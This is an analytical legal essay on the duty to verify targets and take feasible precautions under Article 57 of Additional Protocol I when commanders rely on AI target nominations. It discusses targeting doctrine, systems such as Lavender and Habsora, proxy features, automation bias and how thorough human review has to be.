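# The duty of feasible precautions when commanders rely on AI target nominations

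## The rule, the people it binds and the AI tools that nominate targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs what the parties to a war may do to each other and to civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is one of its main texts. Article 57 of the Protocol lists the precautions an attacker must take to protect civilians, including checking that a target is lawful. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence both to propose targets and to do some of that checking, so it matters what the article requires of the people in charge.

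Article 57(1) sets the general duty that whoever conducts military operations must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Article 57(2)(a)(i) is narrower and more demanding. Anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as a hospital has. Feasible roughly means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Here the term also covers people whom an enemy may lawfully attack, such as soldiers. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would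 be excessive.

These precautions serve two more basic rules. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, and attackers verify a target to find out whether it is one. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Verification has to come first because an attacker can't weigh harm against advantage without knowing what the target is, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

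A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Additional Protocol I had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. For these three states, the duty must come from customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from practices states follow because they consider them legally binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, part of a large study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concluded that constant care and feasible precautions are both customary duties in civil wars and wars between states. They treated the more specific obligations, including verification, as defining what those duties require. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with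 AI Decision Support Systems*, is slightly more cautious and calls the verification rule "likely" customary.

The US government has criticised the ICRC study's method, partly for the weight it gives to non-binding UN resolutions and the ICRC's own statements, so the study alone would not settle what binds American forces. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is much stronger evidence. Its 2023 revision refers to an "obligation to take feasible precautions to verify" that the objects of attack are military objectives, in a passage that the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, explained the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and added that the Manual gives the Department's views and not necessarily those of the whole government. That caveat leaves a little room for argument,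 but the Department would struggle to deny later an obligation that it teaches its own personnel. Neither side in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a party to the Protocol, so the customary duty is the one that applies to the US strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed at least 157 people according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

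### Who has to verify

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they disagreed about who counted as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland thought the obligations could apply only to the high commands, and Austria thought only a higher level of command could take the precautions. These positions made some sense, since a platoon leader has no satellites or staff of analysts. Switzerland entered a reservation to Article 57(2) when it ratified in 1982 but withdrew it in 2005. According to Sari, the dominant view in state practice is now that the obligations have no such cut-off by rank.

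The UK Ministry of Defence set out that view in its *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004). The test is whether a person has "any discretion in the way the attack is carried out". Responsibility therefore runs from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. People who merely carry out an order have a smaller duty. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that it would breach the proportionality rule, but only if they have the authority to do so and it is practically possible. The Manual's example is a pilot in the Kosovo conflict of 1999 who had already launched a weapon at a radar site when he noticed a church close by. He steered the weapon away and it exploded harmlessly in a wood.

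The discretion test suits AI-assisted targeting far better than the Swiss view. When analysts reject some of a program's proposals and pass the rest up, a rule for generals alone would leave out the people closest to the evidence. The UK test plainly covers the officer who approves the strike and the planners who prepare it. It very probably covers an analyst with real power to reject a proposal, though an analyst who only forwards a list is a harder case. The test does not cover the software, because the treaty places its duties on people and states. A program can do part of the checking, but a commander who gives it that task keeps the legal duty.

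### The targeting cycle

Armed forces usually take several steps between suspecting a target and striking it. NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9* (2021), describes a cycle of six phases. To see how the steps that bear on verification work, suppose intelligence staff suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets.

Work on the warehouse begins with target development. Analysts record in a target folder where the building is, what it looks like, what it is for and why it matters to the enemy. The warehouse is still only a candidate at this stage. Intelligence staff then carry out quality control, assessing whether the material in the folder is accurate. They might ask how old the satellite images are, or whether the informant has been right before.

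Validation is the formal legal check. The commander or a delegate chairs a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, which decides whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether attacking it would fit the commander's objectives and the rules of engagement. If the answer to both is yes, the warehouse goes on a list of validated targets. If it had turned out to be a clinic, it would have gone on the no-strike list.

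Staff then nominate validated targets for the coming period of operations. Doctrine uses "nomination" only for this step. Planners work out which weapon would suit the warehouse and how much civilian harm to expect, and the commander approves a ranked list that serves as a formal order to attack. Just before the engagement, the crew must make a positive identification by confirming, by sight or with sensors, that the building in front of them is the approved one. NATO defines this as providing "reasonable certainty" that an entity with a known function and location is a valid military objective.

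Days or weeks can pass between validation and the strike, and the board that validated the warehouse worked from a file without seeing the building. If the rockets were removed on Tuesday and a charity moved in on Wednesday, a legal opinion from Monday is of little use. For reasons like this, Sari, who maps the legal duty onto the targeting cycle, concludes that each step performs only part of the verification.

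NATO calls this sequence deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is the shorter version, for targets that nobody found or chose in time for the deliberate process, and it usually happens within the current 24 hours. Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher pulls out of a side road. Operators find it, fix its position and identity, and track it so that they don't confuse it with another truck. The officer with authority to approve the engagement then checks the rules of engagement and the estimate of civilian harm, and decides. Doctrine calls this step "target". The engagement follows, and then an assessment of the results. The checks are in principle the same ones the warehouse went through, but a single cell often makes all of them in immediate succession, so there is less time and fewer people look at the target afresh.

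### Where AI tools enter

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform a human decision but does not itself apply force. Militaries also use such systems for supplies and maintenance, but this section concerns those that produce AI target nominations, which are proposals to attack a particular person or object. The term is broader than the nomination step in doctrine because an AI target nomination may come at the start of the targeting cycle, when the warehouse first comes to anyone's attention.

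Sari finds AI-enabled tools at every stage from discovery to execution, although no existing system automates the whole process. Discovery is the most natural use because it involves sifting more data than analysts can get through. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, applies image-recognition software to aerial video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects. Other tools compare a candidate's physical or technical signature with the features of a category of target, which helps build the target folder as well as find the target. Software can also support validation at a later stage. Israel's Habsora system ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data before it issues an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. Armed forces reportedly use AI to rank targets too. Quality control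 has proved harder to automate because judging a source's credibility is difficult to reduce to a formula.

In the dynamic targeting cycle, AI tools are mostly used for finding, fixing and tracking targets. Lattice, made by the US company Anduril, combines data from many sensors to detect, track and classify objects of interest. Some decision-support systems can also estimate the expected civilian harm from a strike, which the approving officer must consider.

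Two Israeli systems show how much of the targeting cycle such tools might take over together. According to a 2024 article in +972 Magazine, which Wolf uses as an illustration without vouching for it, a system called Lavender scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human reviewers reportedly checked only that the person was male. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", then tracked the people on the list and alerted operators when one of them reached home. The article's factual basis is disputed. If it is right, software did most of the target development and later most of the finding, with very little human review in between.

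An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends the Israeli practice and places the use of AI in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of targeting, followed by corroboration and review by legal advisers. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the systems have moved into core functions such as identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tool used only at the start still determines what later reviewers see. The value of their review depends on whether they have any evidence that did not come through the same tool.

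### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the international debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, which are easy to confuse with AI tools that nominate targets. The US Department of Defense uses the term for a weapon system that can choose its targets and attack them with no more human input after someone has switched it on. Such a system need not contain any AI; Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that landmines sometimes count. A clearer example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that can attack a radar without anyone knowing its location beforehand. It circles over an area, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile radars and dives on a match.

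At least one human decision comes between the output of Habsora or Maven and any use of force. Blanchard and Bruun note that a false identification by such a decision-support system harms civilians only if a person acts on it, whereas one by an autonomous weapon can kill at once. Decision-support systems are also used across several phases, while autonomous weapons operate in the execution phase.

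Article 57 is concerned with the human decision. A weapon like the Harpy has to do some of the verification itself after launch, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty permits that. Decision-support systems don't raise this question, because a person with a legal duty to verify still decides after the system makes its recommendation. But this safeguard may be mostly formal. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, can turn the human into a passive approver of recommendations. If an officer approves every proposal within seconds, the system still counts as decision support, but the officer's review gives civilians almost no protection.

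The volume of proposals makes this a realistic worry. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits AI decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds around the clock. Reviewers working in parallel could spend longer on each target if a force assigns enough of them.

In the warehouse example, a program might have picked the building out of satellite images, matched the lorries outside to a military type, linked a suspect's phone to the address and ranked the building near the top of the day's list. The commander then receives a proposal with supporting evidence that comes largely from the same software. The commander still has a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. What checks are left for the commander to make?

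## What it means to verify a target

Nominating the warehouse amounts to claiming that it is a lawful target. To verify that claim, the commander and staff have to establish from evidence whether it is true. Article 57 does not list steps for doing so. The ICRC, which drafted the text, explained during the negotiations that it had kept the wording flexible so that each party could make the rule more precise to suit its own forces.

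The article poses two legal questions, but in an odd order. Read literally, it requires an attacker to confirm that the target is not civilian before confirming that it is a military objective. Sari points out that this makes little sense, because the law defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. It is simpler to ask whether the warehouse is a military objective and, if it is, whether another rule still forbids the attack. For example, a dam that powers an arms factory may be a military objective but still have special protection because attacking it would release a flood.

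The duty to verify a target is one of conduct, so it is judged by how carefully the attacker checked. States rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, a standard the UK thought unrealistic. An attacker who checks thoroughly and still hits a civilian building has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. Bombing a building on a hunch may break it even if there turn out to be rockets inside.

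### Four components

Sari divides verification into four components: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and individuation, which means confirming that the weapon is about to hit the same target that someone checked.

An attacker has to gather information about a building's surroundings as well as the building itself, because its legal status can depend on what is happening around it. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol listed land and air reconnaissance as ways to identify a target, and treated a complete lack of information about a military objective as ruling out an attack. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the basis of the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. This declaration protects commanders from being judged on information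 that emerged later, but it does not excuse them for ignoring a source they could easily have checked.

Some of what they gather will be wrong, so they also have to assess its reliability. The first feasible precaution listed in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. The Air and Missile Warfare Manual, an expert restatement of the law, calls for reliable, up-to-date sources and warns that the enemy may be spreading false information. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. For the warehouse, staff might ask whether the suspect still owns the phone.

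Legal characterization means applying the law's definition to the facts. It is the only component that Article 57 states expressly. The warehouse would be a military objective if it held rockets, but not if it held flour for the town. An analyst can have every fact right and still get this step wrong, for instance by treating a bakery as a military objective because soldiers sometimes buy bread there.

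Individuation means picking out the right object. During the Kosovo war, NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building, an example Wolf takes from the legal literature. Nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. Positive identification normally guards against such mistakes in the targeting cycle, but completing that procedure does not always establish that a target is lawful. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that a crew may sometimes obtain a formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that reveals nothing about the object's legal status.

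Sari's four-part scheme is one of several ways to divide up verification. Under Australian doctrine, attackers locate and observe a target and then assess it, and the lawyer Ian Henderson counts two stages, gathering information and assessing it. All these schemes cover much the same work. Sari's is more useful for AI because it separates reliability and individuation from the rest, and a program can go wrong on either while the legal reasoning looks sound.

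### Why attackers must verify the target and not just its type

Suppose a force's lawyers have correctly concluded that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives. That doesn't establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher. It might be an ice-cream van, an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's short version of the same argument.

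The wording of Article 57 supports this reading, since attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", which are specific targets rather than categories. The ICRC's 1958 draft rules had already separately required that a target belong to a category of recognised military importance and that the attacker had "duly identified" it.

Military manuals are consistent with this. Under the Danish manual, verification covers anything that could help clarify the specific nature of the person or object. The Norwegian manual requires a force that plans an attack on a person to locate "the right person", and to identify that person again if it loses sight of them. Under both manuals, the duty continues after someone is put on an approved target list, and the force must keep reassessing the designation, using sufficiently current intelligence, until it attacks.

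Sari also relies on the tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars. In *Strugar* (2005), on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges held that a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was no defence. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević* (2009), the case of a Bosnian Serb general at the siege of Sarajevo, the Appeals Chamber rejected the argument that the character of the zones attacked made the attacks lawful. It held that the distinction between civilian and military had to be drawn case by case. That reasoning would count against a program that nominated every large building in a district where the enemy was known to keep rockets.

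These judgments support the argument only indirectly, because the defendants faced charges over attacks on civilians, not over a failure to verify. The Israeli Supreme Court addressed verification more directly in its 2006 *Targeted Killings* judgment, which required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army believes to be taking part in hostilities. Such information can only be about a particular individual.

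Armed forces legitimately make decisions about whole classes of targets. A commander may declare an armed group hostile, and soldiers may then attack members they have positively identified. But the soldiers must still establish whether the man in front of them is a member. Sari's argument does not specify what sort of evidence they may use. A program's general record of success does not by itself verify a particular target, but it could be part of the evidence.

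### Wolf's stages

Wolf comes at verification from the other side, asking at what points in the use of a decision-support system someone could make a mistake that ends with an attack on a civilian. The answer is a sequence of stages, here applied to members of an armed group:

1. Legal qualification. Commanders and lawyers decide that active members of the group are lawful targets.
2. Choice of method. The force decides how to find the members, perhaps with a program whose proposals analysts review, or with analysts alone.
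3. Choice of features. Someone settles which traits will mark a person as a member.
4. Classification. The program marks a particular resident as a member, and an analyst accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. Identification and location. Staff work out where that resident is, which again involves choosing a method and choosing features.

A soldier at a checkpoint usually has to decide only whether a man belongs to a group or whether he is a particular person. If all members of the group are lawful targets, the soldier must decide whether the man is a member and doesn't need to know his name. If the target is one named commander, the soldier must decide whether the man is that commander. When a program picks names out of a database, the force must decide both whether the named person is a member and whether the person it is about to attack is the one named. The program may correctly identify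 a resident as a fighter, but the force may then kill his cousin, who was carrying his phone.

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible covers all the stages. Most examples in the legal literature concern qualification, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf imagines a force that studies a factory carefully, correctly concludes that it is a lawful target, and then orders its pilots to bomb from too high to tell it from the civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only qualification, the force could lawfully undo that work through careless identification. Wolf concludes that because Article 57 exists to protect civilians, it must apply wherever a precaution could make a mistaken attack less likely.

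For identification this is convincing, and the treaty's wording leads to the same place. It is harder to accept for the choice of method and features. An engineer at a software company may have chosen the features years before the war, and that engineer neither planned nor decided upon any attack. The argument from purpose also has no obvious stopping point. Better satellites and better training for analysts would make mistakes less likely too, yet it would be strange to find a duty about defence budgets in a rule addressed to people planning an attack. (Not everyone would find it strange. Sari cites Kimberley Trapp, who derives from the rule an obligation on states to develop the means of gathering information, in proportion to their resources.)

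A narrower reading achieves most of what Wolf wants while keeping the duty on the people Article 57 names. A commander who uses the program in an attack relies on its method and its features, so assessing the reliability of the information includes finding out whether they are any good. The engineer's bad choice then becomes a problem for the commander if the commander could feasibly have discovered it.

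### Proxy features

The choice of features matters because programs rarely detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make a person or object a military objective, from proxy features, which only correlate with the determinative ones. For example, if a force may attack certain people because they are carrying ammunition for an armed group, a camera that can detect them carrying it detects a legally determinative feature.

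The law allows attacks on enemy soldiers because they belong to the armed forces, and a uniform is a proxy for that membership. It is very good evidence because most armies make their soldiers wear uniforms and can stop others from wearing them. Armies have always relied on proxies, and doing so is not improper in itself. Whether a particular proxy is acceptable depends on how strongly it correlates with being a lawful target.

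Members of armed groups who hide among civilians show no sign of membership as reliable as a uniform. But a program can combine many weak proxies into what Wolf calls a composite, which can be strong evidence. Wolf illustrates this with invented numbers for ten traits, each of which makes membership only slightly more likely. Someone with all ten might have a 90% probability of being a member. With nine, the probability might fall to 80% or 75%, depending on which trait is missing, and with eight to 70%. Some traits count against membership. If the group has almost no women, learning that a person is female might lower the probability to 0.1%.

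Several traits together are strong evidence that someone is a fighter only if each trait carries separate information. Wolf cites media reports that describe Israel using traits such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of phone and frequent changes of address. A fighter in hiding may well change both phone and address, but so may a family that has fled bombing three times. The family's changes have a single cause, so a program that treated them as separate evidence would be too confident that repeatedly displaced civilians were fighters.

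Proxies can also stop working when a system is used in a different setting. Wolf describes a program trained on data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The program may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of membership in the armed group. If the force then uses it in a region where civilians share the fighters' ethnicity, it will mark more of those civilians as targets.

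Objects raise the same problem. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, so it detects the same thing that its operators have characterized as a military objective, an emitting enemy air-defence radar. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like and searches for a match. The warehouse nomination depends even more on proxies. Military lorries outside and a suspect's phone at the address are reasons to suspect that the building holds rockets. An analyst who confirms that the lorries and the phone are there has verified only the proxies and is still inferring that the building is a military objective.

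### Which components a machine can perform

Software can gather information and help assess its reliability, for instance by flagging an old photograph or a conflict between two sources, though judging an informant's credibility remains hard to automate. It can also distinguish a particular target from others, by matching a face or by tracking a vehicle from detection to strike.

Legal characterization is harder to place. Wolf found few signs that states intend to use AI to decide which classes of people are lawful targets, but a program can apply a category that people have already defined. This works best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and air-defence radars. A warehouse becomes a target only because of how someone is using it, which a general profile of warehouses will not reveal.

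Whether the law allows a force to hand these tasks over is a separate question, and there are three main answers to it.

The strictest view of verification comes from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* takes the same position on those systems but accepts that commanders can, and perhaps should, use them. A program's output may inform the legal determination but must not replace it. The ICRC calls someone who attacks solely on the basis of that output a human "rubber stamp".

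Sari rejects the categorical claim. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but it doesn't reserve the work for them. Damian Copeland has suggested that words elsewhere in the Protocol, such as "doubt", presuppose a human mind. Sari replies that a system adequately applies the rule on doubt if it holds back whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that the question is whether that level is reasonable. On this view, a force could in principle delegate all four components if the system verified well enough and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. But if people can feasibly do some of the checking with more confidence than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal.

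Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules in Article 57 "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that either a person or a machine may complete it. On this view, the standard should be the best possible application of the rules rather than the best a human could manage. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, who denied in 2019 that operating a weapon manually has any intrinsic value. Jensen also cites Ekelhof's example of a pilot in bad weather who bombs a target he cannot see and has not investigated. The pilot trusts the cell that validated the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. Such attacks are routine.

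In Jensen's example, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the target before the pilot took off. The example therefore shows that no single person has to do all the verifying, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that a force may go without human verification altogether. Jensen is more convincing in observing that states have not agreed on any rule requiring human judgement, although Greece and Germany, among others, believe that the law already demands some human control.

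Sari's reading of the text is stronger than the ICRC's, but most of the case against the ICRC concerns autonomous weapons. Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before launch if the weapon will choose the target afterwards, and that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information after launch. Neither objection applies to a decision-support system, because a person can examine the nominated building before anyone fires. The remaining objection, that technical and legal tasks blur into each other, is correct, since a program that labels a resident a militant has done more than retrieve data. But the ICRC's position on decision support doesn't depend on a sharp line between those tasks, because it requires a person to consider all the information reasonably available and then decide.

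For the warehouse, the ICRC and Sari would probably both require human checking, because people can inspect a fixed building and can, at present, add something to what the program found. Their positions would differ if programs became clearly better than analysts at the whole task. Sari's condition would then require less human checking, whereas the ICRC would still insist that a person make the legal determination.

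### Confirming a nomination with the same data or with new data

Suppose the program's file on the warehouse contains an eight-day-old satellite image showing lorries of a type the enemy army uses, and a record placing a suspected rocket engineer's phone at the address. Two analysts, Anna and Ben, review the nomination separately.

Anna opens the file, looks at the image and agrees that the lorries are of the military type. She sees the phone on the map, finds the nomination plausible and confirms it. Wolf calls this a human plausibility test, and doubts that an analyst could do much more with the same data, because a program may combine many features and the analyst has little time.

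Anna's review might have caught an error such as the program mistaking bread vans for army lorries. But if the army had sold its old lorries to a haulage firm last year, or the engineer had given his phone to his brother, the file would look the same. She would confirm the nomination whether or not there were rockets in the building. She has verified that the program read its inputs correctly but has gathered no other information, so her legal characterization of the warehouse as a military objective still depends on whether there are rockets inside.

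Ben reads the file too, then asks for a drone flight that morning and finds a report from a nearby informant whose reports have never gone into the program. The drone films men unloading long crates under armed guard, and the informant describes soldiers turning the neighbours away. Either source could have contradicted the file. If the drone had shown families queuing for flour, Ben would have rejected the nomination. He has tested the file against new information from sources that would be wrong for different reasons, so his legal characterization now has much better evidence behind it.

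Ben has to be sure that the informant means this warehouse and not the similar one across the canal, which is individuation on a small scale. The crew still has to positively identify the warehouse after that.

A source that the program has already used is not independent, though it can easily seem so. If the program has drawn on an informant's reports, reading them again only repeats its work, and a second program that uses the same phone records isn't independent either. A check can also use new information but do little to distinguish combatants from civilians. The reported check that people nominated by Lavender were male used a trait that, on Wolf's reading, the system had not applied, but roughly half of all civilians would pass it.

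The Danish manual says only that independent types of information should "preferably" be used, so a review like Anna's is not automatically unlawful. If there is no drone to send and no informant to ask, rereading the file may be all that anyone can do, and the commander must then decide whether the file contains enough evidence for an attack. But if a drone was an hour away and not needed more urgently elsewhere, and the rockets were not about to move, Anna's review alone did not satisfy the duty to do everything feasible.

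## Which precautions are feasible

Whether Anna had to wait an hour for the drone depends on what "feasible" means, and Article 57 doesn't define it. According to *Feasible precautions during urban attacks* (Griffiths, 2021), the delegates who negotiated the Protocol couldn't agree on a definition. Griffiths, a British Army major, writes that some delegations wanted to keep their freedom of military action, while others hoped to restrain the great powers.

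### How the word came into the treaty

The ICRC's 1973 draft had two versions of the duty. Under the one states rejected, attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military objectives. Under the other, they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" this, which the ICRC acknowledged in its commentary would give commanders more scope. Critics at a 1971 conference of government experts had already complained that a strict duty would put too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the intelligence to be certain. Belgium used the civil law distinction between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to use the right means, and classed precautions as a duty of means. Sari recounts that states settled on "feasible" as a compromise.

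What counts as feasible matters most after a strike has gone wrong. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that a state is responsible for a wrongful strike caused by negligence, but not for a mistake its forces made despite taking all feasible precautions. So a state that has bombed the wrong building will usually argue that it took all feasible precautions, and its critics will point to others it could have taken.

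States filled some of the gap with declarations. When the UK signed the Protocol, it declared that feasibility depended on all the circumstances at the time, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". Quéguiner objects that this seemed to let armies put their military interests ahead of humanitarian ones. By the time it ratified, the UK had changed its declaration to define feasible as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account "all circumstances ruling at the time", both humanitarian and military. Belgium, Canada and several other states also adopted this wording, and two later weapons treaties, one on incendiary weapons and one on mines and booby traps, use the same definition. Griffiths writes that the Yugoslav tribunal recognised it in *Galić* as the established position of states.

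The definition covers everything relevant but doesn't rank anything, so some military manuals list factors for commanders to consider. New Zealand's manual lists what reconnaissance and intelligence resources are available, how complete and reliable the existing information is, and how much risk the force would run to get more. Norway's includes tactical considerations and the need to protect one's own forces. Sari mentions competing demands on scarce surveillance aircraft, and the ICRC includes the importance and urgency of destroying the target.

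For the warehouse, most of these factors favour waiting for the drone, which puts no pilot at risk. If a dust storm had grounded the drone, the commander would have had to consider other ways to get the information. Griffiths gives the example of a ground patrol, which may be slower and much more dangerous for the soldiers. Enough danger is a good reason not to send them, but the manuals don't specify how much.

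### Weighing civilian lives against military costs

Wolf proposes that a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians the precaution saves from death or injury. The disadvantages may be delay, the need for extra staff, more risk to the force's own troops, or lawful targets that get away.

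The law of war rarely lets an attacker use the burden of complying with a rule as an excuse. For example, a force may not deliberately bomb a bakery because sparing it would be inconvenient. Wolf argues that the word "feasible" creates a limited exception for verification. Even if a precaution is too burdensome, the attack without it must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and pass the proportionality test. Quéguiner argues that bombing on a mere suspicion that the target is military automatically violates the rule of distinction. A commander who has only a suspicion, and no feasible way to check it, therefore may not attack the target.

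Wolf's test resembles the proportionality rule, but it weighs a check's benefits against its drawbacks, and Wolf says the proportionality standard doesn't govern this comparison. It is therefore unclear whether a small difference between the benefits and drawbacks is enough to decide the matter.

Griffiths reasons similarly about weapons. A force may want to keep its guided bombs for later in the war, but Griffiths thinks it might have to use one today if doing so would help civilians more than lacking the bomb later would hurt the force. This passage concerns a separate precaution, the choice of weapon, but the treaty uses the word "feasible" for both. The passage is therefore some evidence that Wolf's reading isn't just an academic's invention.

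### What 50 hours of checking buys

Wolf illustrates the test with a change that would halve a program's mistakes. For every 1,000 nominations, the change would prevent 100 mistakes if two in ten nominations are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is.

Suppose a program produces 100 nominations and the force will strike all of them unless someone objects. An extra half-hour check on each would take 50 staff-hours in total and catch half of the wrong ones, a detection rate of 50%. If 20 of the nominations are wrong, the check prevents 10 wrongful strikes, or one for every five staff-hours. If only one is wrong, reviewers have an even chance of catching it, so over many such batches they prevent an average of one wrongful strike for every 100 staff-hours.

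Except in an emergency, it's hard to see how a force could defend refusing to spend five hours of an analyst's time to avoid bombing the wrong house. The second case is less clear. A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks for one person, which still seems reasonable if the alternative is killing a family. But if the only available analysts are the ones who warn a city of incoming rockets, diverting them for 50 hours could lead to more deaths than the check would prevent.

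The figures show that the same check is 20 times as effective per hour in the first case, but not how many hours are too many. They also leave out the harm a wrongful strike would do, which depends on whether it hits an empty shed or a full apartment block. They don't count lawful targets that reviewers might reject by mistake, which is a military disadvantage. Nor do they include the delay, which may matter more than the staff time. Ten analysts could finish the work in five hours, while one would need more than a week. The commander also has to know roughly how many nominations are wrong before review, which is why Wolf treats measuring a program's errors as the first precaution to take when choosing the features it relies on.

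A force could also check every remaining nomination again. If 20 nominations were wrong and the first round removed 10 of them, 90 nominations remain. A second round takes 45 hours and catches five more errors, at nine hours per error. A third takes 42.5 hours and catches two or three, at 17 hours per error. This assumes that every round catches half of the remaining errors, which is optimistic unless the reviewers bring in new information each time, as Ben did. Each further round takes more hours for every strike it prevents, and on Wolf's test the force may stop once the next round is no longer worth the time it takes.

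### Objections to the weighing test

Whether a precaution is feasible under Article 57 depends on military considerations as well as on whether it is practically possible. Anna's commander therefore does not have to wait for the drone whenever it can fly, because the consequences of the delay also count. If practical possibility were enough, reviewers could hardly ever stop, because another half hour is nearly always possible. One could object that the treaty requires "everything feasible", not just everything worthwhile, and this objection has some force in close cases. A commander who skips a check because its disadvantages seemed slightly greater than its benefits has not obviously done everything feasible.

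A more basic worry is that hours and lives have no common unit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, lists feasibility among the judgements that the law requires people to make qualitatively and in context, and warns against replacing such judgements with statistical inference. The warning is about the output of AI systems, but it applies equally to a commander who decides whether a precaution is feasible solely from a figure for hours per strike prevented.

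Wolf's test doesn't require a common unit, though. A commander with one drone and two villages to look at already must compare things that can't be measured on the same scale. Knowing that a check takes five hours for each wrongful strike it prevents better informs that comparison and makes refusing the check harder to justify. Human Rights Watch's warning is stronger against Wolf's further claim that commanders must quantify the factors they balance. A force can count staff-hours and estimate errors, but a figure for the military value of a missed target would often be a guess.

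Another problem is that the attacker does the weighing. Commanders under pressure to win will tend to overestimate the harm delay would do to their operations, and the civilians on the other side have no say. Griffiths answers that feasibility can't justify conduct that one wouldn't expect of a reasonable commander in the same circumstances. In principle, a court or an investigator could use that standard to reject a commander's weighing, but they would need to know how many analysts were on duty and what else they were doing, which armed forces seldom publish.

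### When there seems to be no time to check

Half an hour for each nomination is much longer than some reported checks. Human Rights Watch cites the disputed +972 Magazine article, which claims that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender nominated. At that rate, one officer could check about 180 nominations an hour. Half-hour checks would reduce that to two, so a force would need about 90 times as many reviewers to keep the same pace.

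British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its backers said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A commander with a system like this might argue that thorough checking is not feasible at the speed of modern war.

Human Rights Watch rejects that argument. It accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, including operational constraints, but says the concept is "not infinitely elastic". If a party chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it can't use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions, because a force could then reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

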